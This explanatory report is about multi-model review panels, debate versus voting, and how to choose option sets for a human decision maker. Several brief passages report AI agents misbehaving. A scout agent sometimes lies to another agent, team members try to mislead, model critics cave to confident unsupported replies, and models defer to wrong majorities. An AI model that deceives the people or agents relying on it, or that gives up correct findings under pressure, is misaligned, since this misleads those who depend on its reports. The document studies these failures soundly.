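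Two failures suggest why. In one, the auditor confirmed the first critic's hesitant findings and added a speculative one of its own. In the other, the auditor found a real bug but gave in when the first critic replied confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They then changed only the instructions. An auditor that disagreed with a finding now had to cite code that contradicted it or say that it had no such citation. If it had none, the first critic had to settle the matter by citing code. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the designs they compared.

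The gain may be smaller elsewhere, since Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same test. Still, the remedy is easy to copy. For example, a checker that rejects the objection about tubing should have to quote the page of A's bid that includes the tubing.

Companies have published figures from everyday use, but each measures something different. OpenAI's critic is a single trained model, and Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed the code after 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% when OpenAI's coding agent had written the change and 53% when a person had. The critic and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so the gap could exist because both miss the same faults, but authors may also treat comments on the two kinds of code differently.

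Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports figures for a panel. The share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The panel reported something on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines, and engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That last figure is hard to interpret because engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. None of these figures shows how many faults the panel missed. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

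Cloudflare's reviews are much cheaper, at an average of $1.19. In 30 days, its critics completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. People overrode the system on 0.6% of changes. But the system approves changes that have only minor warnings, and nobody needs to override an approval, so the low rate is weak evidence that the findings were right. DoorDash, the delivery company, warns that convenient measures such as acceptance rates and thumbs-up can make a critic look useful. DoorDash instead replays old code changes and checks whether the critic finds real problems that a person could act on.

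Practitioners who build their own panels sometimes let a model judge which findings are false. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* reports about 7% false findings over more than 500 code changes, compared with 30% to 60% when a single model reviewed changes in the same code base. A finding counted as false if a second agent, paired with the critic, refuted it with specific evidence. People then audited about a tenth of the refutations. The article mentions no audit of the findings that the second agent upheld, so any false ones among them would have counted as valid.

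### Asking for an assessment or a refutation

The wording of a critic's task affects what it looks for. A critic asked "Is supplier A a good choice?" may offer only general remarks about the bid, while one told to "find a realistic level of use at which A costs more than B" has to examine the tubing. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You*, an essay by a practitioner, argues for the second kind of instruction. A model assessing a proposal tends to accept its premises, whereas a model told to refute it must construct a case in which the proposal fails.

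The essay recommends two stages with opposite burdens of proof. First, each critic tries to prove the proposal wrong from its own perspective. If a critic can't tell whether its objection holds, the doubt counts against the proposal. Critics may also report that the proposal survived, so they don't have to invent an objection. In the second stage, separate runs try to refute each finding, and doubt counts against the finding. In one case, the critics raised 29 possible faults, and five remained after the second stage. In another, the author had checked and believed a claim that certain terms appeared nowhere in a large archive, and a critic disproved it.

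These are the author's own cases, without a controlled comparison of the two instructions. The nearest controlled evidence, from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), gives reason for caution about the first stage. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models often rejected correct code. More detailed instructions, which also asked the models to explain the verdict and propose a correction, led to more wrong verdicts.

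Jin and Chen did not test an instruction to refute, but a model given one would presumably be at least as prone to find faults that aren't there, so the second stage is essential. To check an objection, they run the original program and the critic's corrected version through the same tests. If the original passes, the critic has not demonstrated a fault. For the pumps, a checker could recalculate the total cost with and without the tubing and see whether A is still the cheapest.

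### Six critics and a change that should not have been made

Most of these safeguards require a critic to point to something specific, which can exclude the question of whether to adopt a proposal at all. *Six AI reviewers improved a PR that shouldn't have existed*, from the software-testing company mabl, describes a proposed code change, or PR, of about 550 lines. Its only effect on the product was one line in a diagnostic log, and its purpose was to measure a number that, according to its own list of limitations, it could not measure. Six critics, each with a different focus, made the code safer, quieter and better named, but none asked whether the company should adopt it.

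The critics had reported the kinds of faults that the system made easy to record, since every finding needed a file and a line number, and every correction needed a before and an after. They had nowhere to record the objection that the whole change was pointless, because it didn't concern any particular line. Qiu and Gill's revised instructions have a similar limit. They allow an objection without a citation, but the first critic must then settle it by citing code, and no line of code can show that nobody needs the program.

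Another lens of the same kind would not have helped, because security, performance and naming are all ways a change can be badly made, and a critic assigned to one of them assumes that somebody wants the change. Critics can also miss problems because they lack information. Cloudflare says that its critics don't fully know why a system was designed as it was and can't confirm that every other system affected by a change has been updated. At the hospital, critics of the proposal to buy from A would not mention 40 unused pumps in a storeroom at another site if the information they were given left them out.

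mabl's solution was to make every critic also give a verdict on the whole change: ship it as it is, split it or cut it. The panel settles this before anyone corrects the details, because work spent on improving code makes people reluctant to delete it. A verdict to cut deletes nothing by itself, since that decision stays with a person. Purpose can also be a lens of its own. mabl's *I built an AI code reviewer of myself* (2026) describes critics modelled on the habits of real reviewers, one of which asks "why?" about every change, and another whether the company already has something that does the job.

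*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* describes a more elaborate version, used for the roughly 5% to 15% of changes that show signs of being too large for their purpose. One agent works back to the original problem and looks for a simpler solution. It must name a specific one or report that it found none. A second agent defends the complexity, but may not cite speculative future needs, and a third decides. If the third agent rejects the approach, the system asks for a rewrite, however good the code is. In the article's example, a well-written change limits how often each user can send requests, although a central gateway already does this for every service.

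A critic of purpose needs different evidence from the others. For the pumps, it should start from the shortage that led to the purchase and the hospital's inventory, then consider what would happen if the hospital bought nothing. This might reveal the 40 pumps in the storeroom. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* leaves it entirely to the person to decide whether something is worth doing, with good reason, because the answer can depend on aims that nobody has written down. For example, the head of procurement may know that a ward is due to open at the other site next spring and will need all of those pumps.

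## Letting advisers argue, vote or merge their answers

Before the head of procurement sees any advice, the hospital's three advisers could read one another's proposals and reconsider their own. The system could instead count their first answers as votes, without discussion, or pass all the answers to another model that combines them.

### Answer, read, revise, vote

The usual procedure for an exchange among models comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs as follows:

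1. Each adviser answers the question alone.
2. Each adviser receives the others' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. The system repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the advisers still differ, the most common answer wins.

Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but "exchange" describes it better because no adviser has to defend a fixed side and no judge rules on the result.

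Du and colleagues mostly ran the exchange for two rounds with three copies of the 2023 version of ChatGPT. On 100 arithmetic problems, one copy working alone got 67% right, a vote among three copies got 69%, and the exchange got 82%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the difference between the vote and the exchange could be due to chance.

When one model reads another's working, it can reach a correct answer that neither gave at first, which a vote between their answers can't do. In one example, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40%, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, because it left out the time to download the first 80 GB again. Bard, Google's model at the time, made a different mistake and answered 100 minutes. ChatGPT then read Bard's working and reached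 the right answer of 160 minutes, which is 40 for the lost download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file. On 20 such problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two together solved 17.

The advisers usually ended in agreement, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then confidently affirmed. Du and colleagues found that the advisers agreed with one another rather readily, and that instructions that made them hold more firmly to their own answers led to longer exchanges and better final answers.

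### Voting without the discussion

These comparisons favoured the exchange, which used at least six answers per problem while the vote used three. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the tests of factual knowledge because they considered the answers hard to compare, though one of those tests was multiple choice.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two ingredients. They had five copies of a model answer the questions in seven tests, counted the first answers, and then let the copies exchange arguments and counted again. The tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and human preferences between pairs of AI responses. The average scores for two small models were:

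| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72% | 62% |
| Vote on the first answers | 77% | 72% |
| Exchange, two rounds, then vote | 74% | 69% |
| Exchange, five rounds, then vote | 71% | 68% |

Most of the gain over a single copy came from voting, and more discussion lowered the score. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the tests, voting and discussion scored within two percentage points of each other.

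With Qwen, however, the vote's whole lead in the average came from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, two rounds of exchange averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies roles such as doctor and psychologist, the exchange also did slightly better on the medical test, at 84% compared with 82%, a difference of five questions.

Some of the earlier enthusiasm for exchange may have come from how researchers scored the answers. A program has to find the final answer in each model's text, and it can miss a correct answer and mark it wrong. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from Du's team on the school mathematics problems, exchange beat the vote by 75% to 67%. When they told the models to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94% to 89%.

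Choi and colleagues also tested discussion on summaries of 30 news articles, where voting is impossible because there are no matching answers to count. The best copy's score barely changed over three rounds, so there is little sign that discussion helps more on such tasks.

### Why talk can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each adviser has a weight for every possible answer. An adviser with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a 3 in 5 chance of answering correctly. It then reads the panel's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each adviser that gave it.

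Suppose there are five such advisers. On average, three of their answers are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 6 and 4, and each adviser is still right 60% of the time. Luck can push a particular panel either way. If all five first answers are right, the weights become 8 and 2, and accuracy rises to 80%. If only two are right, the weights become 5 and 5, and it falls to 50%. Over many questions, these movements cancel out. If p is an adviser's chance of being right, W its total weight and n the number of answers it reads, then:

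expected new p = (pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. Voting does improve accuracy, and a majority vote on the five advisers' first answers is right 68% of the time. A vote after one round of exchange is right about 67% of the time. By then all five have read the same answers and lean the same way, so their errors are no longer independent.

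The result depends on strong assumptions, including that advisers count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the model, reading two wrong answers can only make an adviser less likely to be right, yet ChatGPT solved the download problem after reading two wrong answers, one of them its own. The exchange will raise accuracy if a good argument can correct a wrong adviser more easily than a bad one can mislead a right adviser.

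Choi and colleagues tested how much such an asymmetry could achieve by freezing each copy's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen scored 68% on formal logic, compared with 50% for an ordinary exchange. This method requires knowing the right answers in advance, but they also tried rules that don't, such as having a copy keep any answer that matched the majority. These rules did better than ordinary exchange but, on average, no better than the vote.

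The proof also requires each adviser to be as likely to be right as the average adviser it hears from. This holds for identical advisers that all read one another, but it can fail if some are better or if each reads only some of the others. A mixed panel gains from talking when its better members are harder to persuade. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 50%, an average of 70%. If the better one starts with a total weight of 10 and the weaker one with 2, the better one changes its mind less, and one round raises their average to 73%. If the weights are swapped, the average falls to 67%.

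The measured scores only partly fit the theory. Average accuracy mostly stayed flat from one round of exchange to the next. But Qwen's copies averaged 81% on arithmetic when they worked alone and only 54% after what appears to be the first round of exchange, a drop the theory does not predict.

### Giving way to the majority

In practice, AI advisers don't reliably defer to the best one among them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The teams blended the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Carro and others (2026) found that panels of models also did worse when the rules forced them to agree.

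Models give way to a majority more readily when they are less able to do the task. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people compared the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a rate of 10.4% for the six models that could solve its tasks reliably, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. Each model gave way more often on tasks that were harder for other models, so an adviser is most likely to follow the others on hard questions, where a majority is also most likely to be wrong.

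Earlier research supports this. According to *CONCAT* (2026), studies from 2024 and 2025 found that repeating a wrong answer could draw models away from a right one, and that larger models and initially confident ones resisted better. It also notes a weakness of these experiments, which is that they mostly confront a model with unanimous or carefully controlled opposition, while a model in a working panel is more likely to see several different answers, some right and some wrong.

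### When each adviser holds part of the evidence

So far, every adviser has had the same information, so an exchange between them could at best correct mistakes in reasoning. If the advisers have different facts, a vote can fail even when every adviser reasons perfectly.

Suppose three advisers compare suppliers A and B. All three know that price and delivery date favour A. Each also knows one fact in B's favour that the others don't. One has seen another hospital's records of repairs to A's pumps, one has read the nurses' incident reports, and one has found the price of the tubing. If all the facts matter equally, each adviser counts two facts for A and one for B, so the vote is 3–0 for A. But together they know three facts for B and two for A, so B is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can see the best option only by pooling its facts.

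Stasser and Titus introduced the test in 1985 with a simulated political caucus. Participants read partial descriptions of the candidates that made the best one look worse than he was, then discussed the candidates in groups. Each group's members together had enough information to correct this impression, but the groups tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured at the start. A 2012 review of such experiments, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on facts known to one member. They were also less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

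In August 2026, Anthropic published a version with AI agents. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts that all four held favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to the better one. The agents discussed the choice, then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often a majority voted for the better option. Groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, succeeded in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

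With 400 episodes for each, the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is far too large to be chance. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%, so most of the low-scoring groups did about as well as chance or worse. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the choice itself was not hard. However, Anthropic's comparison changes both the number of agents and what each one knows. Testing a group of four with all the facts would separate the two effects, though that group would presumably do well too.

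In the human experiments, people either never mention the facts that only they know or stop pressing them once a consensus forms. Anthropic sees the same pattern in its agents but doesn't say how often each failure occurred. The two failures need different remedies. The system can address the first by making every adviser list its facts before anyone recommends a supplier, but the other advisers may still give a new fact too little weight.

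Anthropic reports that performance rises with a model's intelligence. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), however, Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success across 15 models. They used HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, five of which they adapted from experiments in which human groups had failed. The models they tested are older than Mythos 5, so both findings could be right if the ability appears only in the strongest models.

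Advisers told to trust a lone dissenter more would do better when evidence is split but worse when a source is false, because they would believe unusual claims more readily. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing contradictions. When the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found a similar trade-off, in which a habit of compromise held back the teams' experts but also protected the teams against members trying to mislead them.

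The hospital's simplest solution is to give every adviser the bids, repair records and incident reports, or to use only one adviser if a second opinion isn't worth getting. Splitting the evidence makes sense when there is too much for one model to examine properly, or when another hospital won't let its records leave its system. *Consilience* recommends that a panel that splits the evidence have a controller to decide when to ask for missing evidence, challenge an unsupported conclusion or end the discussion.

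### One model merges the answers

Choi and colleagues also tested synthesis, with a central copy, or chair, combining the others' responses in each round. After two rounds, this method averaged 66% with Qwen and 61% with Llama, below a single copy working alone. The drop was largest in arithmetic, where Qwen's chair scored 43% and a plain vote 99%. On the medical questions, it did slightly better than the vote. These were small models from 2024, and a stronger chair should make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to use one where a program can count the answers.

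For questions with longer answers, companies sell products that merge the responses of several models. The search company Perplexity launched one, Model Council, in February 2026. According to the technology publication CIOL, it sends the user's question to three models from different developers. A separate model then reviews the responses, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes a single answer that marks where the three agree and differ. Thomson Reuters describes the product's main attraction as what users learn from the disagreement, more than a better answer.

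Microsoft offers a feature with the same name in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. GPT and Claude each write a complete report, and the user can read both. A summary lists where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds.

Researcher also has a mode called Critique, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude revises it for structure, completeness and sources before the user receives it. Microsoft doesn't mention a list of Claude's changes in its instructions, so a user may never learn that the two models disagreed. Users also get Critique if they let the software choose the mode, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026).

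The published evidence for these products is thin. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Critique scored 7 points higher than the best system in an earlier paper on DRACO, a test with 100 complex research tasks. That system was Perplexity's research tool running on Claude Opus 4.6. The two products differ in more than the second model's review, so the comparison doesn't show how much the review contributed. Microsoft also ran its own system and took the competitors' scores from the paper.

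The closest thing to an independent test of synthesis had a less favourable result. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) describe an experiment with Rohit Krishnan in which they blended several models' answers. The blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from only one model. They don't explain there how they judged which ideas were good, and they tested their own blending method, not Perplexity's or Microsoft's. Still, one would expect this loss if a chair gives more weight to points that several advisers make.

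### What a merged answer leaves out

Suppose the chair writes, "Supplier A offers the best value, provided the hospital negotiates the price of tubing and trains its nurses." The advice sounds unanimous. The head of procurement can't tell that one of the three advisers recommended B, or that only one suggested negotiating. She also can't tell that the adviser who preferred B saw the need for training as a reason to reject A, and that the chair turned this objection into a condition.

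Merging can also produce a recommendation that no adviser made. A chair that tries to satisfy every adviser might suggest buying half the pumps from A and half from B. The hospital would then need two kinds of tubing and two training courses. No adviser considered this disadvantage because none proposed splitting the order.

A table of agreements and differences restores some of this information:

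| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A | A | B |
| Price of tubing | negotiate a cap | not mentioned | too high |
| Training | two days per ward | not mentioned | none needed for B |
| Repair records | not mentioned | not mentioned | frequent faults in A |

The table shows her how the advisers split and which facts each one didn't mention. Adviser 2 may have recommended A without knowing about the tubing, so its support for A is weaker evidence than it seems. The repair records appear in only one column, like the decisive fact in a hidden profile. She can ask the first two advisers whether the records would change their recommendation, which a merged paragraph would give her no reason to do.

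But the chair usually writes the table as well as the summary, and can leave things out of both. Microsoft's version offers some protection, because a user who doubts the summary can open the original reports. The table also doesn't show whether two advisers agree because they checked the same fact separately or because they share a misconception. If the advisers have already exchanged arguments, the table should also show their first answers. When all three end up answering A, the third could have changed its answer because it found an error in its reasoning or because it gave in to the others.

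## Choosing which options to keep for the decision maker

By this stage the hospital may have dozens of proposals, since a single adviser can list ten in one reply. The head of procurement will compare only a few of them, called the option set. A formula or model has to pick this set without exact information about what she wants.

Suppose the hospital's next purchase is patient monitors, and four new offers, A to D, remain. The advisers have scored each offer from 0 to 10 on cost, speed of delivery and safety, with higher scores being better. The head of procurement will prioritize one of these three, but the system can only estimate which. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to cost, 0.3 to speed and 0.2 to safety.

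| Offer | Cost (0.5) | Speed (0.3) | Safety (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.6 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5.0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3.7 |

The average weights each score by the probability that it is the one she cares about, so A gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8. If she sees several offers, she can take whichever is best for her priority. A set is therefore worth the average of the best score it contains under each priority.

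### Top scores and dominated options

The simplest rule keeps the k options with the highest average scores. With k = 2, it keeps offers A and B, which as a pair are worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.1. A and C are worth 8.0, although C's average is 1.6 points below B's. This is because B is good in the same situation as A, when cost matters most, while C is good when she needs the monitors quickly.

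Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, point out that choosing the options with the highest average scores would be right if people picked from the set at random. Their example has four laptops and two equally likely types of buyer, one who cares only about battery life and one only about processor speed. The two compromise laptops have the highest averages, 0.55 each, but are worth 0.6 as a pair. The two extreme laptops average 0.525 each and are worth 1.0 as a pair.

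The top-scores rule also works if there is no doubt about what the person wants. If the head of procurement always weighted cost, speed and safety at 50, 30 and 20 percent, A would be her best offer and the other three would only take up her time.

A more cautious rule removes only dominated options. Option x dominates option y if x scores at least as well as y on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule would remove a fifth offer scoring 7, 5 and 3, because A is at least as good on all three criteria, but it would keep all of the original four. It keeps both A and B, however alike they are, because B costs more but arrives sooner.

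With many criteria, most options are better than each rival on at least one. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,938 timetables for a university's final exams, none of which dominates another. The criteria included the number of students with two exams at once, three in a row, or an evening exam followed by a morning one.

Removing dominated options can also discard a good option if a criterion is missing. The fifth offer might be the only monitor the nurses already know how to use, but it would still be removed if nobody scored familiarity.

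Viappiani and Boutilier extend the idea from single rivals to sets. No single offer dominates B, but A is better on cost, C on speed and D on safety, so a person with only one priority never needs B if she has the other three. But if she gave cost a weight of 40% and speed 60%, B would score 6.8 and A and C 6.6 each. That is B's largest possible lead under any weights, so leaving B out lowers the score of her best option by at most 0.2 points.

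### Rules that reward difference

Another family of rules penalises options for resembling the ones already kept. Carbonell and Goldstein proposed the best-known rule, maximal marginal relevance, in 1998, to stop search engines from returning near-copies of one document. It starts with the top-scoring option, then repeatedly adds the option with the highest value of:

λ × score − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar option already kept

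The designer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of quality against novelty. For the monitors, let similarity be 10 minus the average gap between two offers' scores on the three criteria. A and B then have a similarity of 9.3, A and C 6.7, and A and D 5.3. After A, the rule's second pick depends on λ:

| λ | B | C | D | Second pick | Value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
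| 0.5 | −1.37 | −0.83 | −0.82 | D | 7.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.09 | C | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 0.99 | B | 7.1 |

The best pair comes out only when λ is between about 0.51 and 0.62, and nothing in the formula tells the designer that.

Determinantal point processes, which came from the physics of particles that repel one another, score a whole set at once. Picture each option as an arrow that is longer for better options, with a small angle between the arrows of similar options. The rule favours sets whose arrows span a large volume. For two options with qualities q₁ and q₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the score is:

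q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If each option's quality is its average score and the similarities above are divided by 10, the pair A and B scores about 260. A and C score about 640, the highest of any pair. The system can take the highest-scoring set or draw a set at random, with probability proportional to its score. If it draws pairs this way, it picks A and C only about a quarter of the time.

Operations researchers have a third version, called modelling to generate alternatives. Brill, Chang and Hopkins applied it to land-use planning in 1982. The planner first finds the best plan according to a mathematical model, then searches for the plan that differs from it most while still scoring nearly as well. The planner must again choose how close the scores have to be. If an alternative to A must have an average within 5% of A's, only B qualifies. At 30%, C also qualifies and differs from A more than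 B does, so the method returns C. At 50%, it returns D.

Planners wanted such alternatives because their models left out concerns that were hard to express in numbers, such as whether residents would accept a plan. A very different plan with a similar score might do better on those concerns. Difference rules have the advantage of not needing a list of what the person might want.

Rules that favour dissimilar options may select for differences that don't matter to anyone. If the similarity measure included the colour of the casing, such a rule might fill the set with one monitor in several colours. Measures based on wording are risky too, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of answers with different ideas scored as highly similar. Viappiani and Boutilier instead want options that suit the different preferences a person may turn out to have.

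### The expected value of the best option

The yardstick applied to the monitors so far can itself be the selection rule. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, choose the set that maximises the expected utility of the person's selection. If she always picks correctly, the value of a set S is:

V(S) = the sum, over every priority w, of P(w) × the highest score in S under w

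Price and Messinger had used the same criterion for error-free choices in 2005.

A greedy algorithm builds the set one option at a time, always adding the one that raises V most. It starts with A, at 6.8. Adding B would give 7.1, D 7.8 and C 8.0, so it adds C. Then D raises the value to 9.0, while B would leave it at 8.0. B was worth 0.3 beside A alone but is worth nothing beside A and C. No option can gain value as the set grows, a property called submodularity, and it yields a guarantee. A greedy set of k options is worth at least this share of the best possible set of that size:

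1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

The guaranteed share is 75% for two options and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. This guarantee is weak for the monitors, where the best pair is worth 8.0 and 75% of that is 6.0, less than A is worth alone. In practice, greedy sets usually do much better than the guarantee. The laptops are a hard case because the algorithm starts with a compromise model, which has the highest average, and can't drop it later. It ends with a pair worth 0.8, while the best pair is worth 1.0.

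With 20 proposals there are only 1,140 possible sets of three, so a program can check them all. The greedy method is useful for longer lists. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), an exact search of a database of 506 options took two days, while the greedy method took 0.93 seconds. *Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies the same rule to films, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) applies it to the steps a person could take to reverse an automated decision, such as a refused loan.

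The 2010 paper's main result is that the most valuable set of options is also the most informative set to ask someone to choose from. If the head of procurement picks C over A, the system learns that she cares about speed. This suggests a way to repair a poor set, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration. It replaces each option with the one that would be best for someone who had picked it. If the set is A and B, someone who picks B probably wants speed, and C is best for speed, so C replaces B. A stays, and one step has turned a pair worth 7.1 into the best pair.

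She could also just state her priority. If it is speed, the system can show her only C. A set is more useful if she can't say what she wants until she sees what she would give up with each offer. Viappiani and Boutilier note that people often form their preferences while deciding.

### When the person sometimes chooses wrongly

If the person never makes a mistake, an extra option can't lower the value of a set. But she may misread an offer, or take the first one that looks acceptable. In the simplest of Viappiani and Boutilier's error models, she picks each option other than the best with the same probability, β. With k options she is right with probability 1 − (k − 1)β, so a longer list means more mistakes. For the monitors:

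- A and C are worth 8.0 − 4.2β.
- A, C and D are worth 9.0 − 11.5β.
- All four are worth 9.0 − 13.9β.

| β | A alone | A and C | A, C and D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.80 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.80 | 7.58 | 7.85 | 7.61 |
| 0.2 | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.70 | 6.22 |

Keeping D no longer helps once β reaches 1/7.3, or 13.7%. At that rate, the decision maker picks a wrong offer 27% of the time when choosing from three offers and 14% of the time when choosing from two. If β is above 19%, she would do better with A alone than with all three. Keeping B, which had no benefit before, now does harm at any error rate above zero.

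D is especially risky because it is a poor choice for anyone whose priority isn't safety. If she wants the cheapest monitor and picks D by mistake, she gets a score of 2 instead of 9. People presumably make mistakes this large less often than small ones. Another of the error models accounts for this by making the probability of picking an option proportional to e^(γ × score), where a higher γ means a more careful chooser.

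In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, options are scored from 0 to 1 and γ is set to 3. A person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the worse one 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.047. Between options worth 1 and 0.99, the person picks the worse one almost half the time but loses only 0.005 on average. The largest average loss of the three is 0.089, for options worth 0.66 and 0.33, where the person picks the worse one 27% of the time. An option set therefore loses most from options that are much worse than the best one but close enough to it that people often choose them by mistake.

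Experiments are needed to measure how often people choose wrongly and how many opinions they use well. A designer who has to guess can still calculate how high β would have to be before the last option did more harm than good.

### Sets with a stated chance of containing the right answer

Some decisions, such as identifying a disease from a scan, have a right answer that someone eventually learns. For these, a method called conformal prediction can build sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs a model that gives each possible answer a probability, and a collection of past cases with known answers. The procedure is as follows:

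1. For each past case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high number means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. Sort these numbers. With n past cases and an acceptable error rate α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose number is below this threshold.

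If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the model gives more than a 20% chance. The set may contain one answer in an easy case and four in a hard case. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, though more accurate probabilities give smaller sets.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, so a hospital that calibrates the system on adults can't rely on it for children. It also holds only on average. If 80% of cases are easy and the set always contains the right answer for those, it can miss the right answer in half of the hard cases and still contain it in 90% of cases overall.

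Coverage also differs from value because it treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose the "right" monitor is the one that best fits the head of procurement's priority. The set of A and C then contains it 80% of the time, and the set of A, C and D always does. For someone whose priority is cost, B is nearly as good as A and D is terrible, but coverage counts a set without A as the same failure whether it contains B or D.

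Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether conformal sets help people. Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right answer equally often. They also told participants how often that was and let them choose an answer outside the set.

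On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed three answers, and the differences were unlikely to be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the size of each set, which indicates how uncertain the model is. But the conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer wrong answers to consider. People given the sets were not always faster than people without help.

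A stricter design requires the person to choose from the set. Straitouri and colleagues first tested this design only with simulated experts. Later, in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 images. They showed people every set that a conformal method could have produced for each image, so they could compare large and small sets for similar images. People were more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the images were not too easy. They were also more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could ignore it.

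A person who can choose only from the options the system keeps can't correct it when it leaves out the right answer, and is then certain to be wrong. The designer therefore has to balance the risk that the system omits the right answer against the risk that the person fails to pick it from the set. A smaller set makes the choice easier but is more likely to omit the right answer.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri and others, 2025) applied the idea to a series of connected decisions. In a game about containing wildfires, an AI narrowed the actions that participants could take at each step. These participants scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and at least 2% higher than the AI alone. Outperforming both is what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, which is rare, although the margin over the AI was small.

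### Keeping the disagreements that matter

The head of procurement also needs to see some of the objections to the offers. A useful test is whether an objection would change her choice if it were true. Suppose her priority is cost, and a critic says that A's price omits a software licence, so its cost score should be 7 instead of 9. B's score is 8, so the objection would change her choice from A to B. If the critic had said 8.5, she should buy A either way and wouldn't need to see the objection.

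Decision theorists measure this with the value of information. For a question with several possible answers, it is:

the sum, over every answer r, of P(r) × the value of the best option if r is true − the value of the option that looks best now

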